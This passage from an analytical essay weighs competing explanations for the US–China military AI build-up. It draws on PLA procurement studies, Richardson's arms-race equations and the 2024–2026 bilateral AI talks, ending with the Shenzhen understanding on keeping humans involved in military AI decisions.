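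Starting the story in 2014 also makes the United States look like the first mover simply because of the date chosen. Work presented the Third Offset as an answer to Chinese and Russian weapons. Those weapons were a response to a way of fighting that the United States had developed to stop Soviet tanks and that, Work thought, had made a strong impression in the 1991 war against Iraq. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted in European-Security's *Deputy Secretary*, likewise thought that competitors had read American doctrine, watched American forces in battle and used those forces' strengths against them. The Third Offset probably made Chinese strategists take AI seriously sooner, and it gave them a strong argument for funding. There is much less reason to think that the PLA would have ignored AI without it.

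### A common cause

The United States and China may both be responding to the same advances in AI. If so, their strategies would appear at about the same time and resemble each other even if neither government cared what the other was doing.

Several of the texts support this objection. Hagel gave commercial technology as one of his reasons, and Hegseth described it as the fuel of the race. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by the translators of China's 2017 plan, places the plan within a worldwide enthusiasm for AI that it says had caught on in China as much as anywhere. If the objection is right, countries outside the rivalry should also behave in much the same way. The State Council wrote in 2017 that the major developed countries were all adopting AI strategies, and the 2019 white paper describes Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India as reorganising their forces.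 Those countries have rivals of their own and several are American allies, so they are an imperfect test of the objection.

The war in Ukraine may be a second common cause, but only of decisions made since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Hegseth drew on Ukraine when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, but his January memo doesn't mention the war. A Chinese officer who has watched cheap drones destroy tanks could want drones even without having read any Pentagon strategy.

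The objection applies better to China's 2017 plan than to the Third Offset. The State Council wanted to modernise the economy and had a promising technology for doing so, and it would very likely have written a similar plan if the United States had been a friendly country. The Pentagon was worried about a rival's missiles first, then looked for a technology that could help. American officials sought a new advantage because of the rivalry, and they chose AI because the technology was progressing.

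The two countries can respond to the same new technology and still react to each other. Each considers what the other will do with it, and this can affect how fast they build and what risks they accept. An army with no serious rival would still buy software to manage its spare parts, but it would have much less reason to order that speed come before careful alignment. The rivalry also affects commercial AI, since it is one reason governments subsidise the technology and restrict its sale.

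### What officials write for

Strategy documents are poor evidence of motive because the officials who write them want something from the reader, often money. Both sides chose figures that made their own spending look modest and necessary. In 2015 Work cited the growth of China's budget to support his own. China's 2019 white paper used a different measure, putting the country's military spending at about 1.3 percent of GDP from 2012 to 2017, against about 3.5 percent for the United States. It then argued that this left a "wide gap" between what China spent and what its security required.

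Whether an official document mentions a rival can also depend on its intended readers. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that didn't name China. A day later the Pentagon released the summary of its AI strategy, which treated Chinese military AI as a threat to the international order, as Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) reported. American policy towards China had not changed between the two dates. In 2014 Hagel spoke to an audience that included many industrial leaders and told them that they knew what was at stake, according to the physics institute AIP. The Chinese white paper's stated purpose is to help foreigners understand China's defence policy, so China had good reason to present that policy as defensive.

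The omission of a rival is just as hard to interpret. Hegseth's memo may leave out China because he cared more about speed than about any one country, or because senior Pentagon officials didn't need to be told about China. The memo also has a classified annex, and the 2018 text is a public summary of a classified strategy. The most specific claims about what China is building are probably in the classified material.

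Outsiders can follow some of the arguments around American texts because officials testify to Congress, rival offices leak, and retired generals such as Shanahan criticise the policy publicly. Chinese official texts usually appear only after the disagreements are over, and they present the result as the unanimous application of Xi Jinping's thought. It is almost impossible to tell from them whether a passage on AI came from the PLA, a ministry or a state-owned company trying to sell its products.

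The official strategies do offer some evidence of motives. The white paper lists what the spending increases since 2012 had paid for, and puts better pay and living conditions for the troops first, ahead of new weapons. That order is what one would expect of an institution looking after its own members, and it has little to do with the United States. The PLA's purchase notices are better evidence of which AI ambitions it is funding, because it writes them for suppliers rather than for foreign governments.

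## What the Chinese army buys, and from whom

PLA units often advertise for new software. Two studies from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, use procurement notices from January 2023 to December 2024 to examine the PLA's AI buying. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which a military buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 award notices, which name the winner of a contract and usually give the price.

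Each explanation predicts a different pattern in these documents. If the PLA is reacting to American forces it fears, it should ask mostly for ways to counter them, and its requests should change when those forces do. If it is reacting to a perceived gap, its requests should cluster where Chinese officers think they are behind. If bureaucratic momentum drives its purchases, established institutes and companies should keep winning contracts, and requests should suit the unit writing them but have little to do with any foreign country. These predictions sometimes overlap. American submarines, for example, threaten China and are also more advanced than its own.

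### How the researchers chose the documents

The researchers used keywords to find notices that might concern AI and an OpenAI language model to judge each one. For award notices, a person settled the cases where the keywords and the model gave different results. Their broad definition covered anything that might involve AI, hardware such as autonomous vehicles and AI chips, and the collection or labelling of data. Words as general as "data" and "server" counted in favour of including a contract, as did specific terms such as "neural network", so some of the 2,857 contracts may involve little AI.

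Probasco and colleagues then read a large subset of the requests, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later studies, so the drones that dominate the American budget debate hardly appear. They describe where they noticed a lot of activity rather than count requests by task, because some requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. Outsiders can't easily check that impression, since the requests are no longer online and the researchers, citing the requests' sensitivity, don't identify the ones they quote.

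All the documents were public, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The studies therefore cover the cheaper and less secret part of what the PLA buys.

### How the PLA buys

China modelled its defence industry on the Soviet Union's, in which officials ran production from the top. Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, writes that this model still strongly influences the industry and that powerful interests want to keep it. Ten state-owned groups controlled the industry in the mid-2010s. Their combined profits had risen from 15 billion yuan in 2004 to 120 billion in 2015, which gave them a financial reason to keep the model.

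The PLA gradually opened parts of its procurement system to outsiders. It launched a procurement website in 2005. Lewis (2005), in *PLA Procurement Website*, saw this as a small step towards getting soldiers the equipment they needed. In 2014 the PLA let civilian firms make 108 types of training equipment, according to SCMP's *PLA allows civilian firms to supply kit*. People's Daily Online's *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less* (2015) reported that the first open tender on the PLA's separate weapons website, in April 2015, was for protective masks, supply containers and similar goods worth about 90 million yuan. In 2017 Laura Zhou of the South China Morning Post wrote that the PLA was inviting private companies into research projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan. A handful of large state-owned companies still supplied most of its needs.

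A private firm also needed permission to bid. Depending on how sensitive the work was, it might need a secrecy certificate, a quality certificate, a production licence and a separate review of its fitness as a contractor. Chinese officials admitted in a 2014 policy document, which CSET translated as *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, that the reviews were slow and cumbersome. Janes reported that the PLA later tried out a simpler registration. But many of the requests in the CSET collection still required bidders to have at least three years of operating experience, which keeps out new companies. A young AI laboratory's models can still reach the PLA if an older firm installs them.

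The buyer is usually part of the PLA, such as a unit or a research laboratory, and less often a state-owned arms company. It may announce that it intends to buy something, ask for quotations or hold an open tender, sometimes through an outside agency. Experts evaluate the bids, and the award notice lists the winner and up to three bidders. The buyer can also pick a supplier without a competition and publish a notice of its choice.

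AI is a small part of what the PLA buys. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, estimate that the PLA's procurement platform publishes around 25,000 notices a day, more than all the AI requests CSET found in two years.

### American ships, submarines and satellites

Several PLA buyers wanted AI that could recognise submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on their targets, or build three-dimensional images of small objects under water. Others wanted to predict the sea's temperature and salt content and to record its normal background noise, all of which help in finding submarines. Buyers also asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite signals.

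Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is emphasising AI that could counter American advantages. This is the best evidence in either study that the PLA is reacting to the United States. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. American forces also rely heavily on satellites.

The evidence is less direct than the conclusion suggests. Many of the maritime requests were for forecasts of tides, waves and fog, which any navy needs. The researchers assumed a military purpose because the PLA was asking, and they inferred the link to American submarines partly from what they already knew of Chinese worries. In the space requests, the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects, so some buyers may only have wanted to track satellites. "Algorithm" in those requests may have meant ordinary orbital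 mechanics, without any AI.

Even a request clearly about American submarines doesn't show whether the PLA wants to find them for defence or attack, since the same sonar software would work for both.

Much of what the army asks for has no connection with the United States. One buyer wanted a security system with more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another asked for a tool that could search a phone's payment records for signs of gambling, perhaps to check up on soldiers. Other requests were for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet and a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of another epidemic like COVID. These requests fit a military that also protects the Party's rule at home, and units that want help with their own routine tasks.

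The timing of the requests would be a stronger test than their content of whether the PLA is reacting to the United States, but the data cover only two years and the award notices for early 2023 are incomplete. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 percent. The disclosed value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent, faster than China's official defence budget, but any of the three explanations could account for that.

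DeepSeek is a better clue to timing. In March 2025, two months after the company released its reasoning model, a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber operations training system that worked with DeepSeek's models, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. PLA units wanted to use a good, free model that a Chinese company had released, and were not responding to a new American weapon.

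### Software for officers the PLA doesn't trust

Many of the requests were for decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest what a commander might do. Some buyers wanted to predict unrest or political tension from news, social media and business data. Others wanted to pick targets or coordinate weapons, and one asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

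Many armed forces want such systems, of which the American Maven Smart System is an example. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA also wants them because it doesn't trust its own officers to make good decisions. Software might make up for some of the combat experience its commanders lack.

If that is right, the PLA is responding to a deficiency at home that would exist whatever weapons the United States bought. It is still a perceived gap in one sense, because officers only have to be better than the enemy's, and the PLA's main concern is the American military. But cutting the Pentagon's AI budget wouldn't make Chinese officers more capable, so it would do little to reduce this demand.

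The requests alone can't establish that the PLA wants decision aids because it doubts its officers' ability. Buyers don't usually state such a reason, and an army that trusted its officers completely might order much the same software. For evidence of this motive, the researchers rely on other writing about the PLA, including Chinese writing.

### Small contracts and large suppliers

Most of the requests had small budgets, and buyers often wanted delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think that many were trials and that the PLA didn't expect every one to succeed. The awards were also small on average. The 2,090 award notices that included a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each.

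McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, out of 1,560 winners. They counted a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. In the table, the numbers of state-owned companies and their contracts are calculated from the study's other totals, and the averages leave out contracts without a published price.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Published value | Average contract |
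|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Companies outside state ownership won the most contracts, but state-owned companies won 63 percent of the published contract value. China Electronics Technology Group, which once had a joint venture with Harris, led the state-owned companies with 90 contracts from 155 bids. Research institutes and laboratories within these companies accounted for more than half of the state-owned companies' share. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, won 114 between them.

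Bureaucratic momentum would predict the lead of these older institutions, but they may also win because they have the best engineers and the right security clearances. The contracts are far too small to produce the "follow-on imperative" that Kurth saw in American aerospace, since $747,000 won't keep a production line open. If the PLA does reward its big suppliers in that way, it is probably through the major weapons contracts that the studies don't cover.

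Even a small contract can be valuable to a company. McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that does well on a public tender can gain access to unadvertised PLA work, often with better profit margins, and that registered military suppliers also receive subsidies. These benefits give thousands of companies a stake in continued military spending on AI. The study identified 3,789 organisations that bid at least once.

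McFaul and colleagues also found that state-owned companies won 63 percent of the contracts they bid for, while private firms and research institutions each won 61 percent. They see the similar rates as a challenge to the idea that state-owned firms face little competition. The comparison is weak because they chose the 338 organisations for having won at least twice, which excludes firms that bid and never won and raises the success rate of every group. Award notices also list only the three most competitive bids, so lower-ranked bids are not counted as losses, and some contracts had no competition.

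The category of private companies is also blurred, since it includes any firm that doesn't report state ownership. iFlytek Digital won the most contracts in this category, with 20. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when a group that included iFlytek executives reportedly took it over. Sichuan Tengden, another private supplier, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone called the TB-001. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016. Private companies have brought some competition into the PLA's buying, but some of the people running them come from the old defense industry.

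Charles Sun, a policy analyst, goes further in *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), arguing that private firms deliver most of China's military AI. Private firms do lead in number of contracts, but the state-owned companies in the table won more than twice as much by published value. His claim holds up better for DeepSeek, where Cheung and Lau also found that private companies had won most of the contracts. Small firms are well suited to installing a free model quickly, and Cheung and Lau suggest that state companies are slower to adapt.

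### Fraud, bans and purges

Shanxi 100 Trust, a company of 266 people in a coal-mining province, was one of the biggest winners of DeepSeek contracts. It had clearance for classified work and said that Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year for submitting false documents with a bid.

Sun thinks small firms in this market are strongly tempted to cheat because the PLA wants AI faster than honest suppliers can provide it. He warns that the number of contracts is therefore a poor guide to what the PLA can do. An American analyst who judges the technological gap by counting Chinese contracts will include some whose suppliers exaggerated.

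Fraud is common among established suppliers too. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports that Natto Thoughts, a threat-intelligence group, found at least 21 penalties against Chinese cybersecurity vendors between 2021 and 2026, all for misconduct in bidding rather than faulty products. The PLA keeps a private warning list, a list of suspended firms and a public blacklist for the worst cases. In January 2026 it banned Beijing TopSec, a network-security company, for life after an investigation into collusion with other bidders. *Zero Tolerance in Military Hospital Procurement*, by the lawyers Li, Chen and Wu (2026), notes that suspensions can extend to other businesses controlled by the same legal representative.

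In November 2025 the PLA suspended three of the Seven Sons defense universities over alleged bid-rigging, according to *China’s Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025) from NTD, an outlet hostile to the Communist Party.

Some of the corruption was on the buyers' side. In 2025 the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, banned 116 suppliers and 74 bid evaluators after an investigation that went back to 2016. In *China's rocket force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation*, Wei traces the wider crackdown to the fall of the defence minister, Li Shangfu, in 2023. Li had run the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons buying, from 2017 to 2022. According to SCMP's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*, the department began looking in July 2023 for cases in which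 insiders had leaked information or helped favoured companies to win.

The crackdown continued into the summer of 2026. In June, Party investigators targeted Bian Zhigang, a senior defence industry official (Zhang, *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown*, 2026). In August, a court jailed Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of the defence industry regulator, for ten years for taking more than 55 million yuan between 2008 and 2025 (AsiaOne, *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft*, 2026). Later that month, the PLA asked the public for tips about violations in Rocket Force procurement (AsiaOne, *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force*, 2026).

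These cases show that many people in China's defence sector profit from contracts whatever the United States does. The bureaucratic explanation requires this, but this alone doesn't prove it. A bribe usually decides which company gets the contract, and collusion raises the price, but neither has to increase the amount of AI that the PLA orders. Corruption may slow the build-up if money goes to firms that can't deliver or if honest officials become afraid to approve contracts.

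The purges also show how exposed these organisations are to Xi, who can remove the officers in charge, whereas an American service that dislikes a decision can appeal to Congress. Sun cites a count of more than 100 purged generals and lieutenant generals. He suggests that the purges help private firms, because old friendships between buyers and suppliers now count for less. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require comparing contracts from before and after the purges, which neither CSET study attempts.

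### Orders from above and ideas from below

Many orders in China still come from the top, as they did in the Soviet Union that Evangelista studied. Xi has told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation, and between late 2012 and October 2016 he attended more than 30 publicly reported events on the military and its technology. Cheung (2019) thinks much of the defence industry's progress would probably not have happened without leaders who could overrule its divided bureaucracy.

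Xi's reforms also moved weapons buying from the General Armament Department, which ran it until the end of 2015, to the Equipment Development Department. The old department's bias towards the ground forces had hindered the management of weapons for the whole PLA. The reformers also promoted a committee of military scientists, which then reported directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA.

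But several years earlier, *Innovation in China's Defense Research, Development, and Acquisition System* (Cheung, 2011) had described a change in the other direction, from the old top-down model towards one in which weapons developers and military users influence each other.

The adoption of DeepSeek looks even less like the Soviet pattern. It is close to the one Evangelista found in the United States, in which researchers spot a technical possibility and win over the military. A private company built the models for its own purposes, and military researchers then argued for using them. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology and a state aircraft design institute in Chengdu published articles making the case. Experts at the PLA's academy for artillery and air defence warned that the company's most powerful reasoning model was too big for small drones and that a smaller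 one sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

Local governments also invest in weapons companies. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi, two regions in southern China, invested in Sichuan Tengden, whose TB-001 drone was one of the first complete weapons systems known to have come from a company not owned by the state. A government that has invested in a drone maker will want it to win orders, much as Ohio's members of Congress will want orders for Anduril.

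China's leaders thus seem to set the direction, while individual units, institutes and companies find many of the products. Their role probably looks larger in the public notices than it is, because the notices omit the missiles, ships and aircraft that leaders control most closely. Still, if ideas for military AI do come from these units, institutes and companies, the build-up can continue for a long time without a new American programme to prompt it.

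### American comparisons and export controls

No study has searched American military notices for the same keywords over the same years, so it is hard to say whether 9,000 requests is a lot. If the Pentagon's units ask for just as many cameras and translation tools, much of what the Chinese army requests would look like ordinary modernisation. Spending is also hard to compare, because the published Chinese figure leaves out secret awards. The awards it does include are together worth less than half of the $1.3 billion limit on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System.

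The CSET researchers also use their findings to argue for particular American policies. Probasco and colleagues warn that relaxing the chip controls would help the PLA. They cite the PLA's requests for American chips, as McFaul and Bresnick do. *Pulling Back the Curtain* is more cautious about restricting work with Chinese universities, and warns that a blanket ban could harm American science.

The researchers' policy preference is a reason to be careful with claims that rest on their judgement, such as how strongly the PLA is concentrating on American weaknesses. It doesn't make their data wrong, and other researchers have found similar demand for American chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that the PLA looked for Nvidia hardware through a network of institutions and companies between 2019 and 2025.

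Sun uses some of the same evidence but is much less sure that the controls work. He argues that the controls have pushed private firms towards Huawei's chips and made the firms more dependent on the state, which gives them a reason to prove their loyalty by working for the PLA. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), also found demand for Huawei chips among PLA affiliates, but could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen.

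Probasco and colleagues also want the Pentagon to buy technology faster, partly because the PLA's deadlines are so short. Cheap Chinese trials, some of which the PLA probably expected to fail, have thus become an argument in Washington for buying faster. American planners may soon have less information about Chinese purchases. Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registers and court records, and Sun fears that it will restrict access to procurement notices too.

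## How the three causes could be told apart, and what the 2026 agreements show

A frightened state, a state with powerful weapons offices and a state that overestimates its rival could all order the same drones, so even a complete list of each military's purchases wouldn't show the reasons for them. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a situation in which each explanation predicts different behavior, and a simple model of arms races helps to find one.

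The usual model is a pair of equations that Lewis Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, worked out between the world wars:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first country spends *x* a year on its military and the second spends *y*. Three terms determine *dx/dt*, the rate at which the first country's spending is changing.

The first term, *ky*, is the reaction to the rival. If *k* is 0.2, the first country adds 0.2 units a year for every unit its rival spends. The term *ax* is resistance to the cost from taxpayers and other ministries, which increases as military spending grows. The last term, *g*, is the country's own drive, which would push spending up even if the rival spent nothing. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* have the same meanings for the second country.

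The security dilemma works through *k* and bureaucratic momentum through *g*. But Richardson called *g* "grievances", and had in mind ambitions and resentments between states. China's *g* would therefore include its wish to control Taiwan as well as the interests of its arms companies. A large *g* shows that a country isn't simply copying its rival's spending, but it doesn't show that arms companies are the reason.

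The race settles down if the reactions are weak enough compared with the costs. Suppose the first country permanently spends one extra unit. The second country's spending settles *l/b* higher, and the first country responds by adding *k/a* times that increase. If *kl/ab* is less than 1, which is Richardson's stability condition *ab* > *kl*, each round is smaller than the last and spending levels off.

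For example, if both reactions are 0.05, both costs are 0.1 and both countries' own drive is 10, each round is a quarter the size of the one before, and both countries' spending settles at 200. Without any reaction, each would have settled at 100, so the rivalry doubles their spending. If the reactions rise to 0.2, each round is four times larger than the last, and spending grows without limit. Richardson's equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and he didn't think governments had to behave this way.

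A perceived gap requires a separate equation. The simplest is *dx/dt* = *c*(*E* − *x*), where *x* is the first country's spending, *E* is its estimate of its rival's spending, and *c* is how fast it tries to catch up. Its spending grows as long as *E* is higher than *x*, even if the estimate is wrong. As in Richardson's model, spending is only a stand-in for capability.

### Three explanations for the same growth

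Take an invented case in which both countries spend 100, and the first wrongly believes that the second spends 120. The three explanations can all produce the same growth in the first country's spending:

- Reaction: 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 10
- Momentum: 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10
- Gap: 0.5 × (120 − 100) = 10

Another year of data would hardly help to tell the causes apart. If both countries' budgets grow to 110, the reaction and gap versions predict a further increase of 11, and the momentum version predicts 9. That difference is less than 2 percent of the budget, and outside estimates of China's total differ by far more.

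The reaction and gap versions can't be told apart while the two countries grow in step, because both predict growth of 10 percent a year indefinitely. Their equations also have the same form. If the estimate is always 20 percent too high, the gap version can be rewritten as 0.6*y* − 0.5*x*, which is Richardson's equation with different numbers. A statistician with plenty of data could recover the 0.6 and the 0.5, but would need a record of what the country's officials believed to tell whether it was afraid or misinformed.

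Changing one thing at a time works better. The table shows the growth in the first country's spending immediately after each change.

| What changes | Reaction | Momentum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The rival visibly halves its spending, and the estimate stays 20 percent too high | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| Analysts correct the mistaken estimate, and nothing else changes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
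| The first country's own drive halves | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, the rival's spending drops to 50 and the estimate to 60, so a country that only wants to match its rival can cut its own budget sharply. In the last row, a legislature might have broken up the offices that promote new weapons.

The cut distinguishes the three versions only if the first country can see it. If the rival halves its spending in secret, the first country's estimate stays at 120, and all three versions again give 10.

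Real cases would be harder to tell apart than those in the table. A frightened state also has only estimates to rely on. If it was reacting to the exaggerated 120 all along, correcting the figure would lower its growth from 10 to about 7, so the third row would separate fear from error less clearly. Governments can also have several motives at once. If growth fell from 10 to 5 after the rival's cut, the cause might be half reaction and half momentum, or five-sixths momentum and one-sixth a perceived gap. Telling these mixtures apart would require seeing how the state responded to at least two different changes.

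### What happened when researchers tried it

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. He added the military spending of France and Russia to that of Germany and Austria-Hungary for each year from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increase rose almost in a straight line with the total, as the model predicts when reactions are stronger than costs. But the fit rests on only four yearly increases, and many other accelerating processes would have fitted them too.

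Researchers tested Richardson's model on decades of Cold War budgets, and the results mostly did not support it. They usually checked whether a country's military spending depended on its rival's spending the year before, after allowing for its own previous spending. Hans Rattinger found in 1975 that the budgets of European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact followed bureaucratic routine much more than the other alliance's spending. In 1981, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward studied the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and thought that domestic politics and economics explained their spending better than an arms race did. The same year, Stephen Majeski and David Jones examined a dozen pairs of rivals and found that in most of them, one side's past spending did not help predict the other's.

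That result supports bureaucratic momentum only weakly, because the method favours it. Each year's budget nearly always resembles the previous year's, and a threat that lasts for decades would produce the same resemblance. Charles Ostrom compared an arms-race model of American defence spending with a model of organisational politics in 1977 and found that neither was clearly better.

One government's reaction to another can also be hard to see because governments plan ahead. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that the superpowers forecast each other's spending and responded to the forecast. If they did, their budgets would have moved together, and researchers looking for a delayed response would have missed the connection.

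Researchers found more evidence that the United States reacted to Soviet spending when they looked at what American officials believed at the time. Ostrom and Robin Marra reported in 1986 that American defence spending responded to official estimates of Soviet spending, as well as to public opinion and the budget deficit. This result gives some support to both the security dilemma and the perceived gap, but it can show little more than that.

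The estimates sometimes changed when Soviet forces hadn't. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It had learned that Soviet weapons cost more roubles than it thought, but it had no reason to believe there were more of them. American spending did start to rise a few years later, but by then the Soviet Union had also deployed new missiles and invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the CIA revised its view and concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976, yet the American defence budget kept growing faster than inflation until 1985. As with the missile gap, the correction seems to have affected spending less than a pure gap explanation would predict.

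The collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest historical case to a rival halving its spending. Russian military spending fell openly and by far more than half in the 1990s. American spending, after inflation, fell by about a third from its 1980s peak. In Richardson's terms, reaction to Moscow would account for roughly a third of the peak and America's own drive for the rest. Both estimates are generous. The American decline began before the Soviet collapse, because Congress was worried about deficits, and the remaining two thirds paid for commitments in the Gulf and Korea as well as for bases and factories that were no longer needed.

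In a 2007 survey of this research, Paul Dunne and Ron Smith found few stable relationships of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan were the most convincing exception.

Military AI is a much worse subject for this kind of test. Project Maven began in 2017, so even a perfect American series would have only about ten annual figures. Richardson's equation has three unknowns for each country, even without allowing for delays. DAWG has had a budget line for two years, and China publishes no series. The Pentagon also keeps renaming and merging the relevant offices, which changes what each budget line includes. Both governments classify their estimates of the other. If both countries are buying AI mainly because it has improved, their spending will rise together, which will look like a reaction to each other in the equation.

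Budgets can't yet be used to tell the three causes apart, so the talks between the two governments are the closest available match to the changes listed in the table. An agreement might lower each side's fear, correct its estimates of the technological gap or restrain its bureaucracy, and each of these effects should weaken a different cause.

### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

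That November in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first understanding on a military use of AI that both governments had published. The United States gave up very little by agreeing, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

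Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a system nicknamed the "dead hand" to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. If so, a perceived gap is the most likely reason for a country to break the Lima understanding, because a government that thinks its rival could destroy its missiles has the most to gain from launching them automatically.

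Little followed under Biden. The two countries' separate talks on nuclear arms control had already stopped after a single meeting in November 2023. China declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### From Beijing to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

The talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two leaders had agreed to an official dialogue on AI. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and calls the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments used the word "stability", but Washington promoted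 deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

Diplomats had run the Geneva talks. By 2026, trade negotiators were mainly in charge because they already met often, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters. Fudan's analysts expected them to concentrate on export controls and the governance of AI models. Trade officials don't control military drones, and neither country's military had a visible part in the new talks.

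In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

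Some American statements fit that theory. Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). But Bessent was also leading the preparatory talks with Chinese officials, so he had some reason to sound tough, and the Chinese commentators had an obvious reason to portray the Americans as worried.

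The leaders met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together as the seventh of eight items. It adds separately, after the list, that the two militaries are to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but doesn't connect that memorandum with AI.

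The White House's version was nearly the same in substance, but it used the name "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for the talks. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, including software that is far from superhuman. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. China's list uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. Because the two accounts differ even on the name, what they say about harder matters deserves some caution.

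Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel could still help if, for example, an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, because a prompt explanation might stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. But the caller could be lying, and the channel gives the other side no way to check.

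China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the leaders wanted to use the dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports a speech on 10 November by Bessent, who wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

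### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their understanding on military AI is known mainly from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

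The first of these rules, taken literally, would forbid the automatic guns that already protect warships from missiles. The last would allow a general to order an invasion and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

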